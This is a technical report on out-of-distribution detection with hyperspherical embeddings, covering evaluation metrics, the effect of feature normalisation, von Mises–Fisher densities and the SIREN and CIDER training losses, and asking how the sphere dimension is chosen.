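# Hyperspherical Embeddings for Out-of-Distribution Detection and the Choice of Sphere Dimension

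## What are out-of-distribution detection and hyperspherical embeddings?

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of recognising inputs that differ in kind from the data a neural network was trained on. Object detectors, which are networks that draw boxes round the objects in an image and give each box a class label, need it because they can confidently mislabel unfamiliar objects. *Unknown-Aware Object Detection* (Du, Wang and colleagues, 2022) shows a road scene in which a detector trained on classes such as cars and pedestrians labels a deer as a pedestrian, with high confidence. The detector has no label for deer, and its training rewarded correct sorting among a fixed list of classes without penalising confident answers on objects outside the list.

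Newer detectors make the same kind of mistake. *Box-conditional Hypothesis Testing for Out-of-Distribution Object Detection* (Lee, Park and Kang, 2026) gives the example of a giraffe that a detector labelled a horse with confidence 0.96. Networks that classify whole images have the problem too. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, and it assigned its chosen digit an average probability of 91%. They trace this to the softmax, which turns a network's raw outputs into probabilities. The softmax uses exponentials, so a small lead in the raw outputs becomes a large lead in probability.

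A network's training data define what is in-distribution (ID) for it. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) formally defines a distribution as out-of-distribution (OOD) if practically all of its probability lies in regions where the ID distribution has practically none. In experiments, researchers usually count an input as OOD if its class is not among the training classes instead, so a blurred photograph of a dog is still ID for a network trained to recognize dogs.

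### Scores, thresholds and error measures

An OOD detector gives each input x a numerical score S(x), which should be high for familiar inputs. It accepts x as ID if S(x) ≥ λ and rejects it as OOD otherwise, where λ is a fixed threshold. Hendrycks and Gimpel used the largest softmax probability as the score. That probability is too high on unfamiliar inputs, as the noise example shows, but it still tends to be lower than on familiar ones, and thresholding relies only on this difference.

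Researchers usually set λ so that the detector accepts 95% of ID data, as in *How to Exploit Hyperspherical Embeddings for Out-of-Distribution Detection?* (Ming, Sun and colleagues, 2022). This requires only ID data, which is convenient because nobody can collect a representative sample of everything a network has never seen. The drawback is that the detector wrongly rejects the other 5% of ID data.

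FPR95 is the share of OOD inputs accepted as ID when the threshold is set to accept 95% of ID inputs. The name is short for the false positive rate at a true positive rate of 95%, where "positive" means ID. *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (Liang, Li and Srikant, 2017) defines it this way, and lower values are better. A second measure, AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), does not require a threshold. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen ID input scores above a randomly chosen OOD input, so 50% is chance and 100% is perfect separation.

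Suppose that six ID objects and four OOD objects receive the following invented scores.

| Score | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | ID | ID | ID | ID | OOD | ID | OOD | ID | OOD | OOD |

A threshold that accepts at least 95% of the six ID scores has to accept all six, so λ is 0.45. Two of the four OOD objects, those at 0.75 and 0.50, also pass, so FPR95 is 50%. AUROC is the fraction of the 24 possible ID-OOD pairs in which the ID object scores higher. Four ID objects score above the OOD object at 0.75, five above the one at 0.50, and all six above each of the other two. That makes 21 of the 24 pairs, so AUROC is 87.5%.

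The same change can affect the two measures differently. If the weakest ID object had scored 0.78 instead of 0.45, the threshold would rise to 0.70, FPR95 would fall from 50% to 25%, and AUROC would rise from 87.5% to about 96%. FPR95 depends heavily on the least typical familiar inputs, and the ranking of two methods can depend on which measure is used.

Some papers reverse this convention. Zhang and colleagues, for example, give high scores to OOD inputs and treat OOD as the positive class. Hendrycks and Gimpel point out that AUROC is the same either way. FPR95 differs, because under the reversed convention it is the share of ID inputs that the detector wrongly flags when it catches 95% of the OOD inputs. In the example above, that is two in six, or 33%. The figures in later sections use the first convention, in which FPR95 is the share of OOD inputs that the detector wrongly accepts.

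Neither measure shows whether the network still performs its original task. For an image classifier, the usual check is accuracy on the known classes, and for an object detector it is mean average precision (mAP). A predicted box counts as correct if it has the right class and overlaps the true box enough. The predicted boxes for each class are ranked by confidence. Moving down the ranking, one tracks precision, the fraction of boxes so far that are correct, and recall, the fraction of true objects found so far. Average precision summarises the trade-off between the two for one class, and mAP is the mean over all classes.

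### Near and far, images and objects

Some OOD inputs are harder to detect than others. *OpenOOD* (2022), the first version of the benchmark that Zhang and colleagues extended, separates near-OOD data, which differ from the ID data only in their classes, from far-OOD data, which also differ visibly in style or domain. For a classifier trained on the ten classes of CIFAR-10, photographs of bottles or apples are near-OOD, while house numbers and surface textures are far-OOD. The distinction is less clear when the known classes are many and varied. For ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, Zhang and colleagues grouped the OOD sets by how hard they were for existing methods to detect, instead of by meaning.

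*FindMeIfYouCan* (Montoya, Gomez-Villa and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar distinction for object detectors, based on both appearance and meaning. Zebras, foxes and beds are near for a detector trained to recognize horses, dogs and couches. The paper adds a "farther" group for detectors trained on driving scenes, which resemble the usual OOD photographs even less.

Image-level detection makes one decision for the whole image, which makes little sense for a street with six cars and a deer. Du, Wang and colleagues (2022) make this point in *VOS* and score each detected box separately. However, Ilyas, Mütze and colleagues (2026) stress in *Out-of-Distribution Object Detection in Street Scenes via Synthetic Outlier Exposure* that the score applies only to boxes the detector proposes. If the detector treats the deer as background, there is no box to score, and FPR95 and AUROC do not count the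 miss. Ilyas and colleagues therefore measure average precision on the unknown objects.

Most object-level experiments nonetheless use the benchmark from the VOS paper, in which PASCAL-VOC or BDD100K is the ID data and parts of MS-COCO and OpenImages are the OOD data. The table lists these datasets, with image counts from Du's doctoral thesis, *Foundations of Unknown-aware Machine Learning* (2025). It also lists the main datasets for image classifiers.

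| Dataset | Contents | Usual role |
|---|---|---|
| PASCAL-VOC | Everyday photographs, 20 object classes such as person, horse and sofa | ID for detectors; 16,551 training images |
| BDD100K | Driving scenes, 10 classes such as pedestrian, truck and traffic sign | ID for detectors; 69,853 training images |
| MS-COCO | Everyday scenes with labelled objects | OOD for detectors; 930 images against PASCAL-VOC, 1,880 against BDD100K |
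| OpenImages | Large, varied collection of photographs | OOD for detectors; 1,761 images against either ID set |
| CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 | Small colour images in 10 and 100 classes, 50,000 for training in each | ID for classifiers, and near-OOD for each other |
| ImageNet | About 1.2 million training photographs in 1,000 classes | ID for larger classifiers |

The benchmark counts every detection on an OOD image as a mistake, which is fair only if the OOD images contain no known objects. The VOS team checked the images by hand, but Montoya and colleagues still found people and dining tables in them, both of which are PASCAL-VOC classes. They also found that Faster R-CNN, a widely used detector, produced no box above its confidence threshold on 59% of the OpenImages OOD images when trained on BDD100K. The published scores for that pairing therefore describe only the other 41%. Both problems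 are reasons for some caution about small differences between methods on this benchmark.

### From an input to a point on the sphere

A score can come from the network's outputs, such as the softmax probability, or from an input's position in the network's internal space. Hyperspherical embeddings are used for the second kind of score. For example, *SIREN* (Du, Gozum and colleagues, 2022) presents a method for training object detectors with such embeddings and applies it to Deformable DETR, a transformer-based detector.

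When a detector trained on PASCAL-VOC processes an image of a giraffe, its encoder (the main body of the network) turns the pixels into a list of 256 numbers for the box around the giraffe. This list is called the feature, and it is the vector that the network computes just before its output layers. The output layers use the feature to produce a class label and box coordinates, as in any detector.

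SIREN adds a side branch, the projection head, which reads the same feature. It has two layers. The first maps the 256 numbers to 16 and replaces negative values with zero, and the second maps those 16 numbers to 16 new ones. With the usual constant terms, this comes to about 4,400 adjustable weights, which is tiny beside the detector. The last step divides the resulting vector z by its own length:

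r = z / ‖z‖, where ‖z‖ = √(z₁² + z₂² + … + z₁₆²).

The squares of the 16 coordinates of r add up to 1, so r lies at distance 1 from the origin. All such points form the unit sphere, which is called a hypersphere when there are more than three coordinates. This makes r the hyperspherical embedding of the giraffe. The OOD score depends on where r lies relative to the embeddings of the known classes.

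Image classifiers work the same way, but on the whole image instead of a box. CIDER, the method of Ming and colleagues, uses an embedding with 128 coordinates.

Dividing a vector by its length discards the length and keeps the direction. For example, (3, 4) and (6, 8) have lengths 5 and 10, and both become (0.6, 0.8). The natural way to compare two directions is by the angle θ between them. The cosine of this angle is called the cosine similarity. For unit vectors a and b, it equals their dot product, a·b = a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + … , and ranges from 1 for identical directions through 0 for perpendicular ones to −1 for opposite ones.

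On the unit sphere, angle and straight-line distance carry the same information. Expanding the square gives

‖a − b‖² = ‖a‖² + ‖b‖² − 2 a·b = 2 − 2 cos θ,

because both lengths are 1. For a = (0.6, 0.8) and b = (1, 0), the cosine is 0.6, and the squared distance is 0.16 + 0.64 = 0.8, which matches 2 − 1.2. Perpendicular vectors lie √2 ≈ 1.41 apart, and opposite ones lie 2 apart, the largest distance possible. Since distance grows whenever the cosine shrinks, the nearest neighbour by distance is also the nearest by angle. Ming and colleagues use this fact to treat cosine similarity and negated distance as interchangeable when they rank neighbours.

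The "dimension" of a sphere can mean either the dimension of its surface or the number of coordinates of the space around it. A circle lies in a plane, where each point has two coordinates, but the circle itself is one-dimensional because a point can move only along it. Likewise, the surface of a sphere in a space of d coordinates has d − 1 dimensions. Ming and colleagues follow the mathematical custom and call the sphere in (n + 1)-dimensional space n-dimensional. The SIREN paper uses "dimension of the unit hypersphere" for the number of coordinates. From here on, the sphere dimension d also means the number of coordinates, so the giraffe's embedding has d = 16, although a mathematician would call the surface it lies on 15-dimensional.

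### The question of dimension

Published choices of d for the projection head differ widely. SIREN used 16 for PASCAL-VOC and 64 for BDD100K, with the same detector and the same 256-number feature. In his thesis, Du describes the choice as a balance between keeping enough information for OOD detection and not having to estimate a distribution in a high-dimensional space. A small d may well make scoring easier, since a von Mises–Fisher distribution (a bell-shaped distribution on the sphere) or a set of nearest neighbours then has fewer coordinates to cover. But a head that reduces 256 numbers to 16 may drop the information that distinguishes a giraffe from a horse, because the network didn't need it to separate the known classes. A poor choice of d may also hurt classification of the known classes, because the head trains together with the encoder and can alter the feature used to predict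 their labels. This report examines how these effects weigh against each other and whether the experiments so far justify any general rule for choosing d.

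## Why place features on a sphere?

The projection head turns an object into a short list of numbers, the vector z, and then divides z by its length. A detector could work without the division, scoring the object by how far z lies from the vectors of known objects. The literature gives two reasons for dividing, even though it discards information the network has computed. Differences in length can distort the distances used for scoring, and vectors of equal length fit a probability distribution that takes few numbers to describe.

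### How length distorts distance

Suppose a network gives two known objects the features a = (3, 4) and b = (6, 8), and an unknown object the feature u = (3, 0). The known features point in the same direction, but b is twice as long as a, and they are 5 apart. The unknown feature points 53° away from both but is only 4 from a, so by distance it matches a better than b does. Dividing each feature by its length reverses this, because a and b then land on the same point and u lands about 0.89 away.

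For any two vectors v and w at an angle θ, the squared distance splits into two parts:

‖v − w‖² = (‖v‖ − ‖w‖)² + 2 ‖v‖ ‖w‖ (1 − cos θ).

The first part depends only on the lengths. It accounts for the whole squared distance between a and b, which is (5 − 10)² = 25. The second part depends on the angle and is proportional to both lengths. Between a and u it is 2 × 5 × 3 × 0.4 = 12, and the first part adds 4, giving a squared distance of 16. A short vector therefore has a small angular part whichever way it points, while two long vectors can lie far apart even at a modest angle. On the unit sphere, the first part is zero and both lengths in the second are 1, so the distance depends only on the angle.

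The example is realistic because ID features are often longer than OOD features. *Block Selection Method for Using Feature Norm in Out-of-distribution Detection* (2022) attributes this to training. A classifier's raw outputs are dot products with the feature, so the usual loss pushes the features of training images to be long. An unfamiliar image tends to activate fewer of the patterns the network has learned, so its feature stays short.

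### Normalised against raw features

Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, measured how much dividing features by their length affects OOD detection. Their KNN score is the negated distance from an input's feature to its k-th nearest neighbour among the training features. They trained a ResNet-50, a common image classifier, on ImageNet and computed the score on its 2,048-number features with and without this division. The OOD images were photographs of wildlife, scenes, places and textures outside the ImageNet classes.

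With normalised features, FPR95 averaged 38.47%, which the paper reports as an improvement of 61.05%. The raw features must therefore have had an FPR95 of about 99%, whether the improvement is in percentage points or relative. A random score would accept 95% of OOD inputs at the same threshold, so raw distance was slightly worse than guessing. The measured lengths fit the explanation above, since ID features were longer than OOD features, which put the ID features far from their own neighbours.

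This network may be an extreme case. Sun and colleagues trained it with a supervised contrastive loss, which pulls the features of same-class images together. Such losses usually compare only the directions of features, so they do little to control their lengths.

A broader test comes from Müller and Hein (2025), in *Mahalanobis++*, who compared raw and normalised features on 44 ImageNet classifiers. They used a different score, the Mahalanobis distance. For a feature z and a class c with mean feature μ_c, it is

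D_c(z) = (z − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ_c).

Here Σ is the covariance matrix, which describes how widely features scatter around their class means in each direction. Multiplying by its inverse measures each deviation relative to the usual scatter in that direction. The detector's score is the negative of the smallest distance to any class. It is based on the assumption that each class follows a Gaussian (normal) distribution and all classes share the same Σ.

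Normalising the features first lowered the average FPR95 from 42.5% to 34.9%. As in the earlier experiment, a ResNet-50 trained with a supervised contrastive loss improved by far the most, from 95.5% to 44.5%. The other 43 models improved by an average of between six and seven points, which is probably a fairer estimate of the effect of normalising on a network chosen without regard to how it was trained.

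Müller and Hein also looked for the cause of poor OOD detection in SwinV2-B, which is an accurate classifier. Its feature lengths vary much more than they would under the Gaussian assumption. Longer features got larger Mahalanobis distances whether the image was ID or OOD, so the detector mistook OOD images with short features for ID ones. Detection improved when Müller and Hein lengthened the OOD features and got worse when they shortened them, which is good evidence that length itself caused the errors. Normalising the features cut the model's FPR95 from 58.2% to 31.3% on NINCO, an OOD set whose makers removed images of known classes.

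The same mechanism explains why the raw score can fail on plain black or single-coloured images, which ought to be easy to reject. These images activate a network weakly and produce short features. Müller and Hein ran 17 sets of such synthetic images through a SwinV2 model and counted a score as failing on a set if its FPR95 was 10% or more. The raw score failed on ten sets and the normalised score on none.

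Normalising made three of the 44 models worse, each by two to three points. Two of these are vision transformers from a training recipe whose features already have well-behaved lengths, so there was little to correct. *A Geometry-Based View of Mahalanobis OOD Detection* (Janiak, Binkowski and Kajdanowicz, 2025) makes the amount of normalising adjustable by replacing z with z / ‖z‖^β. A feature of length 9 keeps that length at β = 0, shrinks to 3 at β = 0.5 and to 1 at β = 1, which is the unit sphere. The best β depended strongly on the model and dataset, and a value chosen from ID data alone typically beat both 0 and 1. For Mahalanobis scoring, the unit sphere is a sensible default but often not the best choice.

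Feature length can also depend on things unrelated to whether a class is known. *Feature Density Estimation for Out-of-Distribution Detection via Normalizing Flows* (2024) points out that a perfect picture of a cat might count as OOD merely because its feature is unusually long. It fits a flexible density model to a classifier's features, and normalising them first substantially improved detection of far-OOD data. In *MARVEL*, Anudeep and Sundaresan (2026) work with medical images, where some diseases are far rarer than others. They note that feature length in such data often correlates with how common a class is. A score that relies on length may then confuse a rare disease with an unknown one.

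### The information in length

If ID features are usually longer than OOD features, length helps tell them apart, which is an argument against normalising. The *Block Selection* paper uses length as the whole OOD score. It measures the size of the activations at one stage of the network, choosing the stage where real training images and artificially altered ones differ most, so it needs no OOD data.

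Scott, Gallagher and Mozer (2021), in *von Mises–Fisher Loss*, show that an embedding's length carries information even when the network classifies by direction alone. They trained classifiers with five losses on four datasets and tested how well this length separates correct answers from wrong ones. On MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, the AUROC was between 0.81 and 0.97 for every loss. On CIFAR-100, it was 0.66 for the standard softmax loss but 0.84 for a cosine loss, which ignores length when classifying.

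The second figure is surprising, because length has no effect on a cosine classifier's output and training does not reward informative lengths. Scott and colleagues suggest that an ambiguous image resembles training images with several different labels, which pull its embedding in different directions and partly cancel out. The average of two unit vectors has length 0.71 when they are 90° apart and 0.5 when they are 120° apart. A short embedding may therefore be a compromise between classes, and dividing by length hides this by making it as long as the embedding of a clear image.

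However, these results concern errors on known classes. A badly written 4 that looks like a 9 is ambiguous but still ID. Length predicts these errors, but it may not separate known classes from unknown ones.

Kasarla, van Spengler and Mettes (2025) provide more direct evidence in *Balanced Hyperbolic Embeddings Are Natural Out-of-Distribution Detectors*. They place embeddings inside a ball of radius 1 with hyperbolic geometry, in which distances grow without limit towards the edge. Points at ordinary distances of 0.5, 0.9 and 0.99 from the centre have hyperbolic distances of 1.1, 2.9 and 5.3 from it. The class prototypes lie near the edge. After training on CIFAR-100, ID images generally lay far from the centre and most OOD images lay nearer to it. This difference cannot appear on a sphere, because all its points are equally far from the centre.

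With 128 coordinates and a KNN score, the hyperbolic method had an FPR95 of 35.83% on far-OOD data, compared with 43.24% for CIDER, the hyperspherical method for image classifiers. The whole difference can't be credited to length, because the hyperbolic network also learned from a hierarchy that groups the classes into broader categories, which CIDER does not use. When Kasarla and colleagues removed the hierarchy and kept the geometry, FPR95 was still better than an ordinary classifier's for four of five scoring functions, but AUROC was better for only three. The geometry seems to help, though less consistently than the full method.

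A third approach normalises features during training but not during scoring. *T2FNorm* (Regmi, Panthi and colleagues, 2023) normalises each feature before the output layer in training, then skips this step when computing the OOD score. The trained network gives ID images features of roughly equal length, and gives OOD images, which lack the learned patterns, much shorter ones. Normalising at scoring time would remove this difference and make OOD images resemble ID images. With the largest softmax probability as the score, a ResNet-18 trained this way on CIFAR-10 had an FPR95 of 19.7%, against 53.4% with ordinary training. On CIFAR-100, the FPR95 was 68.2%, against 78.9%.

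This is consistent with the nearest-neighbour result because the two methods use different scores. With a softmax-based score, a short feature gives small raw outputs, which make the probabilities flat and the score low, so the detector rejects the input. With a distance-based score, the same feature can lie closer to the training features than they lie to one another, so the detector accepts it. Feature length therefore helps softmax-based scores but harms distance-based ones. SIREN and CIDER score by position, so the evidence for normalising is more relevant to them. That evidence is still indirect for SIREN, because Sun and colleagues and Müller and Hein normalised the features of image classifiers after training, whereas SIREN normalises the output of a small head on an object detector throughout training.

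Normalising discards one number per input, the feature's length, which cannot be restored from the embedding. If an unknown animal activates the patterns for a horse weakly but in the right proportions, its embedding falls on the horse prototype. The direction may still carry some of the lost information, though. In the normalizing-flow paper, a density model given only normalised features still produced likelihoods that correlated with the original feature length. In SIREN, the layers that predict classes and boxes still receive the unnormalised feature.

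### A simple density on the sphere

The other reason for the sphere is that it makes probability easier to handle. A detector can judge whether an embedding is typical of a class with a probability density, a function that is high where members of the class usually fall and low elsewhere. In the SIREN paper, Du and colleagues use the von Mises–Fisher (vMF) distribution. For a unit vector r with d coordinates, its density is

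p(r) = Z_d(κ) exp(κ μᵀr), where

Z_d(κ) = κ^(d/2 − 1) / [ (2π)^(d/2) I_(d/2 − 1)(κ) ].

The unit vector μ is the mean direction and serves as the class prototype. The product μᵀr is the cosine of the angle between the embedding and the prototype, so the density depends on r only through this angle. The concentration κ ≥ 0 sets how fast the density falls as the angle grows. SIREN starts every class at κ = 10. At that value, the density is 26% of its peak at 30° from the prototype, 0.7% at 60°, and about 0.005% at 90°. At κ = 0, the exponential equals 1 everywhere, so the distribution is uniform.

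The factor Z_d(κ) is the normaliser, which makes the total probability equal to 1. To find it, one has to add up exp(κ cos θ) over the whole sphere. The points at angle θ from μ form a ring, or its higher-dimensional equivalent, whose size is proportional to sin^(d − 2) θ. The total is therefore proportional to

∫ exp(κ cos θ) sin^(d − 2) θ dθ, for θ from 0 to π.

In general this integral has no elementary formula. Up to simple factors, it is the modified Bessel function of the first kind, written I, of order d/2 − 1. Computers evaluate it by standard numerical methods.

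For the ordinary sphere (d = 3), the normaliser simplifies to Z₃(κ) = κ / (4π sinh κ). As κ approaches zero, this approaches 1/(4π) ≈ 0.080, the uniform density on a sphere of surface area 4π. At κ = 10, the peak density is 1.59, about twenty times the uniform density.

If all classes have the same κ, they also have the same normaliser, and the class with the highest density is the one whose prototype is nearest in angle. SIREN learns a separate κ for each class, so the normaliser also affects which class has the highest density. A tight class, with a large κ, has a higher peak than a loose one, but its density falls off faster.

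Scott and colleagues describe the vMF distribution as the maximum-entropy distribution on the sphere, meaning that it makes the fewest further assumptions among all distributions with the same average vector. It can also be derived by restricting a Gaussian to the unit sphere, if the Gaussian is centred at a unit vector μ and has the same standard deviation σ in every direction. Because ‖r − μ‖² = 2 − 2μᵀr on the sphere, the density there is proportional to exp(μᵀr / σ²), which is a vMF density with κ = 1/σ². The starting value κ = 10 corresponds to σ ≈ 0.32.

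### Two separate savings

Du and colleagues argue for the vMF distribution because it avoids estimating a large covariance matrix, which takes a lot of computation and is unstable in high dimensions. A covariance matrix for d coordinates is symmetric, so it has d(d + 1)/2 free numbers. A vMF class needs only d. Its mean direction has d − 1 free numbers, because the unit length determines the last coordinate up to sign, and κ adds one more.

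The table compares the totals for the 20 PASCAL-VOC classes. The Gaussian totals are for one covariance matrix shared by all classes, as in the usual Mahalanobis score, plus a d-dimensional mean for each class.

| Dimension d | Shared covariance alone | Gaussian total, 20 classes | vMF total, 20 classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 32,896 | 38,016 | 5,120 |
| 64 | 2,080 | 3,360 | 1,280 |
| 16 | 136 | 456 | 320 |

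Replacing the Gaussian with the vMF distribution removes the covariance matrix at any dimension d, while reducing d shrinks the matrix even if one keeps the Gaussian. The SIREN paper does both but tends to mix their justifications. Its introduction says the vMF distribution avoids large covariance matrices, and its discussion of dimension says that a lower-dimensional sphere makes vMF estimation tractable.

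The first claim is as true at d = 256 as at d = 16, so it gives no reason to reduce the dimension. It also matters much less when d is small. At d = 16, SIREN's setting for PASCAL-VOC, the covariance matrix that the vMF form avoids has only 136 distinct entries.

The second claim needs its own support, such as evidence that κ is harder to estimate well when d is large. Tractability, meaning that the density can be computed, is not enough, because Scott and colleagues trained networks with a vMF loss at 128 and 512 coordinates. Training in high dimensions failed without a special way of setting the initial weights, but worked with it.

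A large covariance matrix also doesn't explain by itself why Gaussian scores fail on detectors. PASCAL-VOC has 16,551 training images, so even one object per image, at 256 numbers per object, would give about 4.2 million numbers for estimating the matrix's 32,896 distinct entries. Du and colleagues nonetheless found that the Mahalanobis score on an ordinary Deformable DETR reached an AUROC of only 50.28% on PASCAL-VOC with MS-COCO as OOD data, which is about chance. On BDD100K, with a matrix of the same size, it reached 76.83%. They attribute the failure to the irregular shape of the PASCAL-VOC features, which does not fit a Gaussian. This seems more plausible than a shortage of data.

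The other part of their complaint, numerical instability, is more serious. The Mahalanobis score, unlike the vMF density, requires inverting a matrix, Σ, and directions with almost no scatter make the inverse huge and unreliable. Normalising does not fully solve this. *Don't Collapse Your Features* (2026) projects features onto the unit sphere before computing the Mahalanobis distance, partly for numerical stability, and still adds 0.00001 to each diagonal entry of the covariance matrix so that the inverse exists.

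### The assumption of equal spread

The vMF distribution needs few parameters almost entirely because it assumes isotropy, meaning that each class spreads equally in all directions around its prototype. A Gaussian with a single standard deviation per class, instead of a covariance matrix, would need d + 1 numbers per class, only one more than the vMF distribution. Each class can have its own κ, so some classes may cluster more tightly than others, but no class can spread more in one direction than in another.

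Suppose the embeddings of a class of horses vary mostly with the camera angle, with a standard deviation of 20° in one direction and 3° in another. A horse seen from an unusual angle might lie 40° from the prototype in the broad direction, which is two standard deviations. An unknown animal might lie 30° away in the narrow direction, which is ten standard deviations. A vMF density depends only on the angle from the prototype, so it would rate the unknown animal as the more typical horse. A score with a covariance matrix would rank the two correctly.

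The *Mahalanobis++* experiments suggest that assuming equal spread in all directions does hurt detection with ordinary classifiers. On all 44 ImageNet models, the Mahalanobis distance on normalised features beat the KNN score, which also uses normalised features but measures distance equally in all directions. The average FPR95 was 34.9% for the Mahalanobis distance and 48.9% for KNN. Müller and Hein report that the Mahalanobis distance also beat scores based on cosine similarity to the classes, which are the closest equivalent of a vMF density with one κ for all classes. A detector can therefore discard feature length without assuming equal spread, and this worked better for these networks.

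Unlike these networks, SIREN trains its embeddings to fit the assumption. Among the 44 models, the covariance matrix helped least on the contrastively trained ResNet-50, where FPR95 was 44.5% with the matrix and 47.0% with KNN. This would be expected if training on directions makes clusters rounder, but a single model is weak evidence. SIREN's training also does not guarantee round clusters. Its loss depends only on the angles between embeddings and prototypes, so tight clusters lower the loss whatever their shape. On SIREN's own embeddings, a KNN score, which assumes no cluster shape, works better than the vMF score.

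The standard vMF model also gives each class a single centre. Anudeep and Sundaresan argue that this is too restrictive for classes with varied members, such as diseases that look different from one patient to the next. Their alternative computes a class score from the change in the normaliser when one adds the new embedding r to κμ. This allows curved boundaries between classes, where the usual vMF classifier has straight ones. But the length of κμ + r is √(κ² + 2κ μᵀr + 1), which depends on r only through its angle to μ, so each class still has one centre and the same spread in every direction.

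Using several prototypes per class is a more direct remedy, because a few round patches can cover a long or divided cluster. PALM, a hyperspherical method in Kasarla and colleagues' comparison, uses six per class where CIDER uses one. For CIFAR-100, PALM had a lower FPR95 than CIDER on far-OOD data (38.27% against 43.24%) and a higher AUROC on near-OOD data (78.96% against 75.43%), though other differences between the methods may explain part of the gain. Six prototypes need about six times as many parameters per class as one, but at 128 coordinates this is still less than a tenth of the number in a covariance matrix.

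## How is a network trained to group classes on the sphere?

A prototype and a concentration describe a class well only if its embeddings cluster around one direction, which ordinary training does not ensure. For example, Du and colleagues found the PASCAL-VOC features too irregular for a Gaussian. SIREN therefore adds a second loss during training that pulls the embeddings of each class together. CIDER and its successors do something similar for image classifiers and differ mainly in how they handle the prototypes.

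### SIREN's training branch

SIREN's projection head and the detector's output layers both take each object's feature as input. The output layers learn from the detector's usual losses, while SIREN compares the head's embedding r with one prototype per class. At test time, the class label comes from the detector's classification layer, not from the nearest prototype. Training the projection head can therefore affect labels only by changing the shared feature.

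The added loss treats the sphere as a classification problem. If each class c has a vMF density with prototype μ_c and concentration κ_c, the probability that r belongs to class c is

p(c | r) = Z_d(κ_c) exp(κ_c μ_cᵀr) / Σ_j Z_d(κ_j) exp(κ_j μ_jᵀr),

where the sum runs over all classes. The loss, L_SIREN, is the average of −log p(y | r) over the training objects, where y is an object's true class.

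Suppose that there are three classes, all with κ = 10, and that a horse's embedding has a cosine of 0.8 with the horse prototype, 0.5 with the cow prototype and 0.1 with the sofa prototype. The normalisers cancel, and the exponentials are about 2,981, 148 and 2.7. The horse class gets a probability of 95%, so the loss is about 0.05. When all classes share one κ, gradient descent pushes the embedding in the direction

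κ (μ_y − Σ_j p(j | r) μ_j),

which points towards its own prototype and away from the prototypes it could be confused with. Here the cow prototype has a noticeable effect and the sofa prototype almost none. The push fades as the probability of the correct class approaches 100%.

The value of κ determines how soon that happens. With κ = 1, the same three cosines would give the horse class only 45%. Du and colleagues trained SIREN with several fixed values of κ and measured AUROC on PASCAL-VOC with MS-COCO as OOD data. AUROC was 74.93% at κ = 1, peaked at 77.67% at κ = 10, and was 76.54% at κ = 40. When the network learned a separate κ for each class, AUROC rose to 78.23%. The gain over the best fixed value is small but exceeds the standard deviation of 0.2 points that they report for SIREN over three runs.

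Increasing a class's κ without limit doesn't keep lowering its loss, because a larger κ raises the density only near the prototype. At κ = 10 and d = 16, a small increase in κ raises the density within about 61° of the prototype (a cosine above 0.49) and lowers it farther away. Training therefore tends to give a larger κ to a class whose objects mostly lie within this angle, and a smaller κ to a more scattered class.

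The prototypes also have to follow the embeddings as the network changes. Recomputing the mean of every class would mean repeatedly interrupting training to process the whole dataset. SIREN instead updates a prototype whenever it meets an object of that class:

μ_c ← normalise(α μ_c + (1 − α) r), with α = 0.95.

This is an exponential moving average, in which older embeddings gradually lose influence. An embedding at a right angle to the prototype turns it by about 3°. One unusual horse therefore has little effect, but if the embeddings of all horses drift in the same direction, the prototype moves with them.

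The full training objective is

L_cls + L_loc + β L_SIREN,

where L_cls and L_loc are the detector's usual losses for classes and boxes, and β sets the weight of the new loss. Du and colleagues used β = 1.5. AUROC was about two points lower at β = 0.1 (76.01%) and at β = 2.5 (75.91%). They measured these differences, like those for κ, on the same MS-COCO images as their main results, so the best settings may be slightly tuned to that test.

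SIREN's training improved detection. With a KNN score, AUROC on PASCAL-VOC against MS-COCO rose from 62.15% for the ordinary detector to 78.23%. On BDD100K, it rose from 80.90% to 86.56%. The gain was smaller on Faster R-CNN, from 87.14% to 89.67%, probably because that detector's features were already better arranged. Accuracy on the known classes did not fall, with mAP going from 60.6% to 60.8% on PASCAL-VOC and staying at 31.3% on BDD100K.

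However, these comparisons do not isolate the effect of the loss, because the dimension changes too. The ordinary Deformable DETR is scored on its 256-dimensional features, whereas SIREN is scored on embeddings with 16 or 64 dimensions. The design of the head also matters. When Du and colleagues removed its nonlinearity (the step that replaces negative values with zero), AUROC fell by 4.37 points with the vMF score but by only 0.21 with KNN.

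### CIDER's two losses

CIDER trains an image classifier's encoder and projection head using only losses on the sphere, with no ordinary output layer. To measure accuracy, Ming and colleagues afterwards train a linear classifier on the normalised features from before the projection head. CIDER's encoder therefore learns about the classes only from the sphere losses, whereas SIREN's encoder also learns from the detector's own classification loss.

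The first loss, called the compactness loss, is SIREN's loss with one fixed κ for all classes. Ming and colleagues write it with a temperature τ = 1/κ:

L_comp = average over images of −log [ exp(zᵀμ_y / τ) / Σ_j exp(zᵀμ_j / τ) ].

Here z is an image's embedding and y is its class. τ is set to 0.1, which corresponds to κ = 10, the best fixed value in the SIREN experiment.

This loss pushes embeddings away from the prototypes of other classes, but the push weakens early. Suppose that ten prototypes all lie 75.5° apart and an embedding sits exactly on its own class's prototype. At τ = 0.1, the correct class already has a probability of 99.5%, so moving the classes further apart would barely reduce the loss. This separation is enough for classification, but Ming and colleagues argue that it is not enough for OOD detection, because unfamiliar images often land between the known classes. A fox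 might fall between cats and dogs, for example, and a wider gap would leave it further from both.

CIDER therefore adds a dispersion loss, which depends only on the C prototypes:

L_dis = (1/C) Σ_i log [ (1/(C − 1)) Σ_{j≠i} exp(μ_iᵀμ_j / τ) ].

At τ = 0.1, a pair of prototypes with a cosine of 0.5 contributes about 148 to the inner sum of L_dis, and a perpendicular pair contributes 1, so L_dis acts mostly on the closest pairs. The total loss is L_dis + λ_c L_comp, with λ_c = 2.

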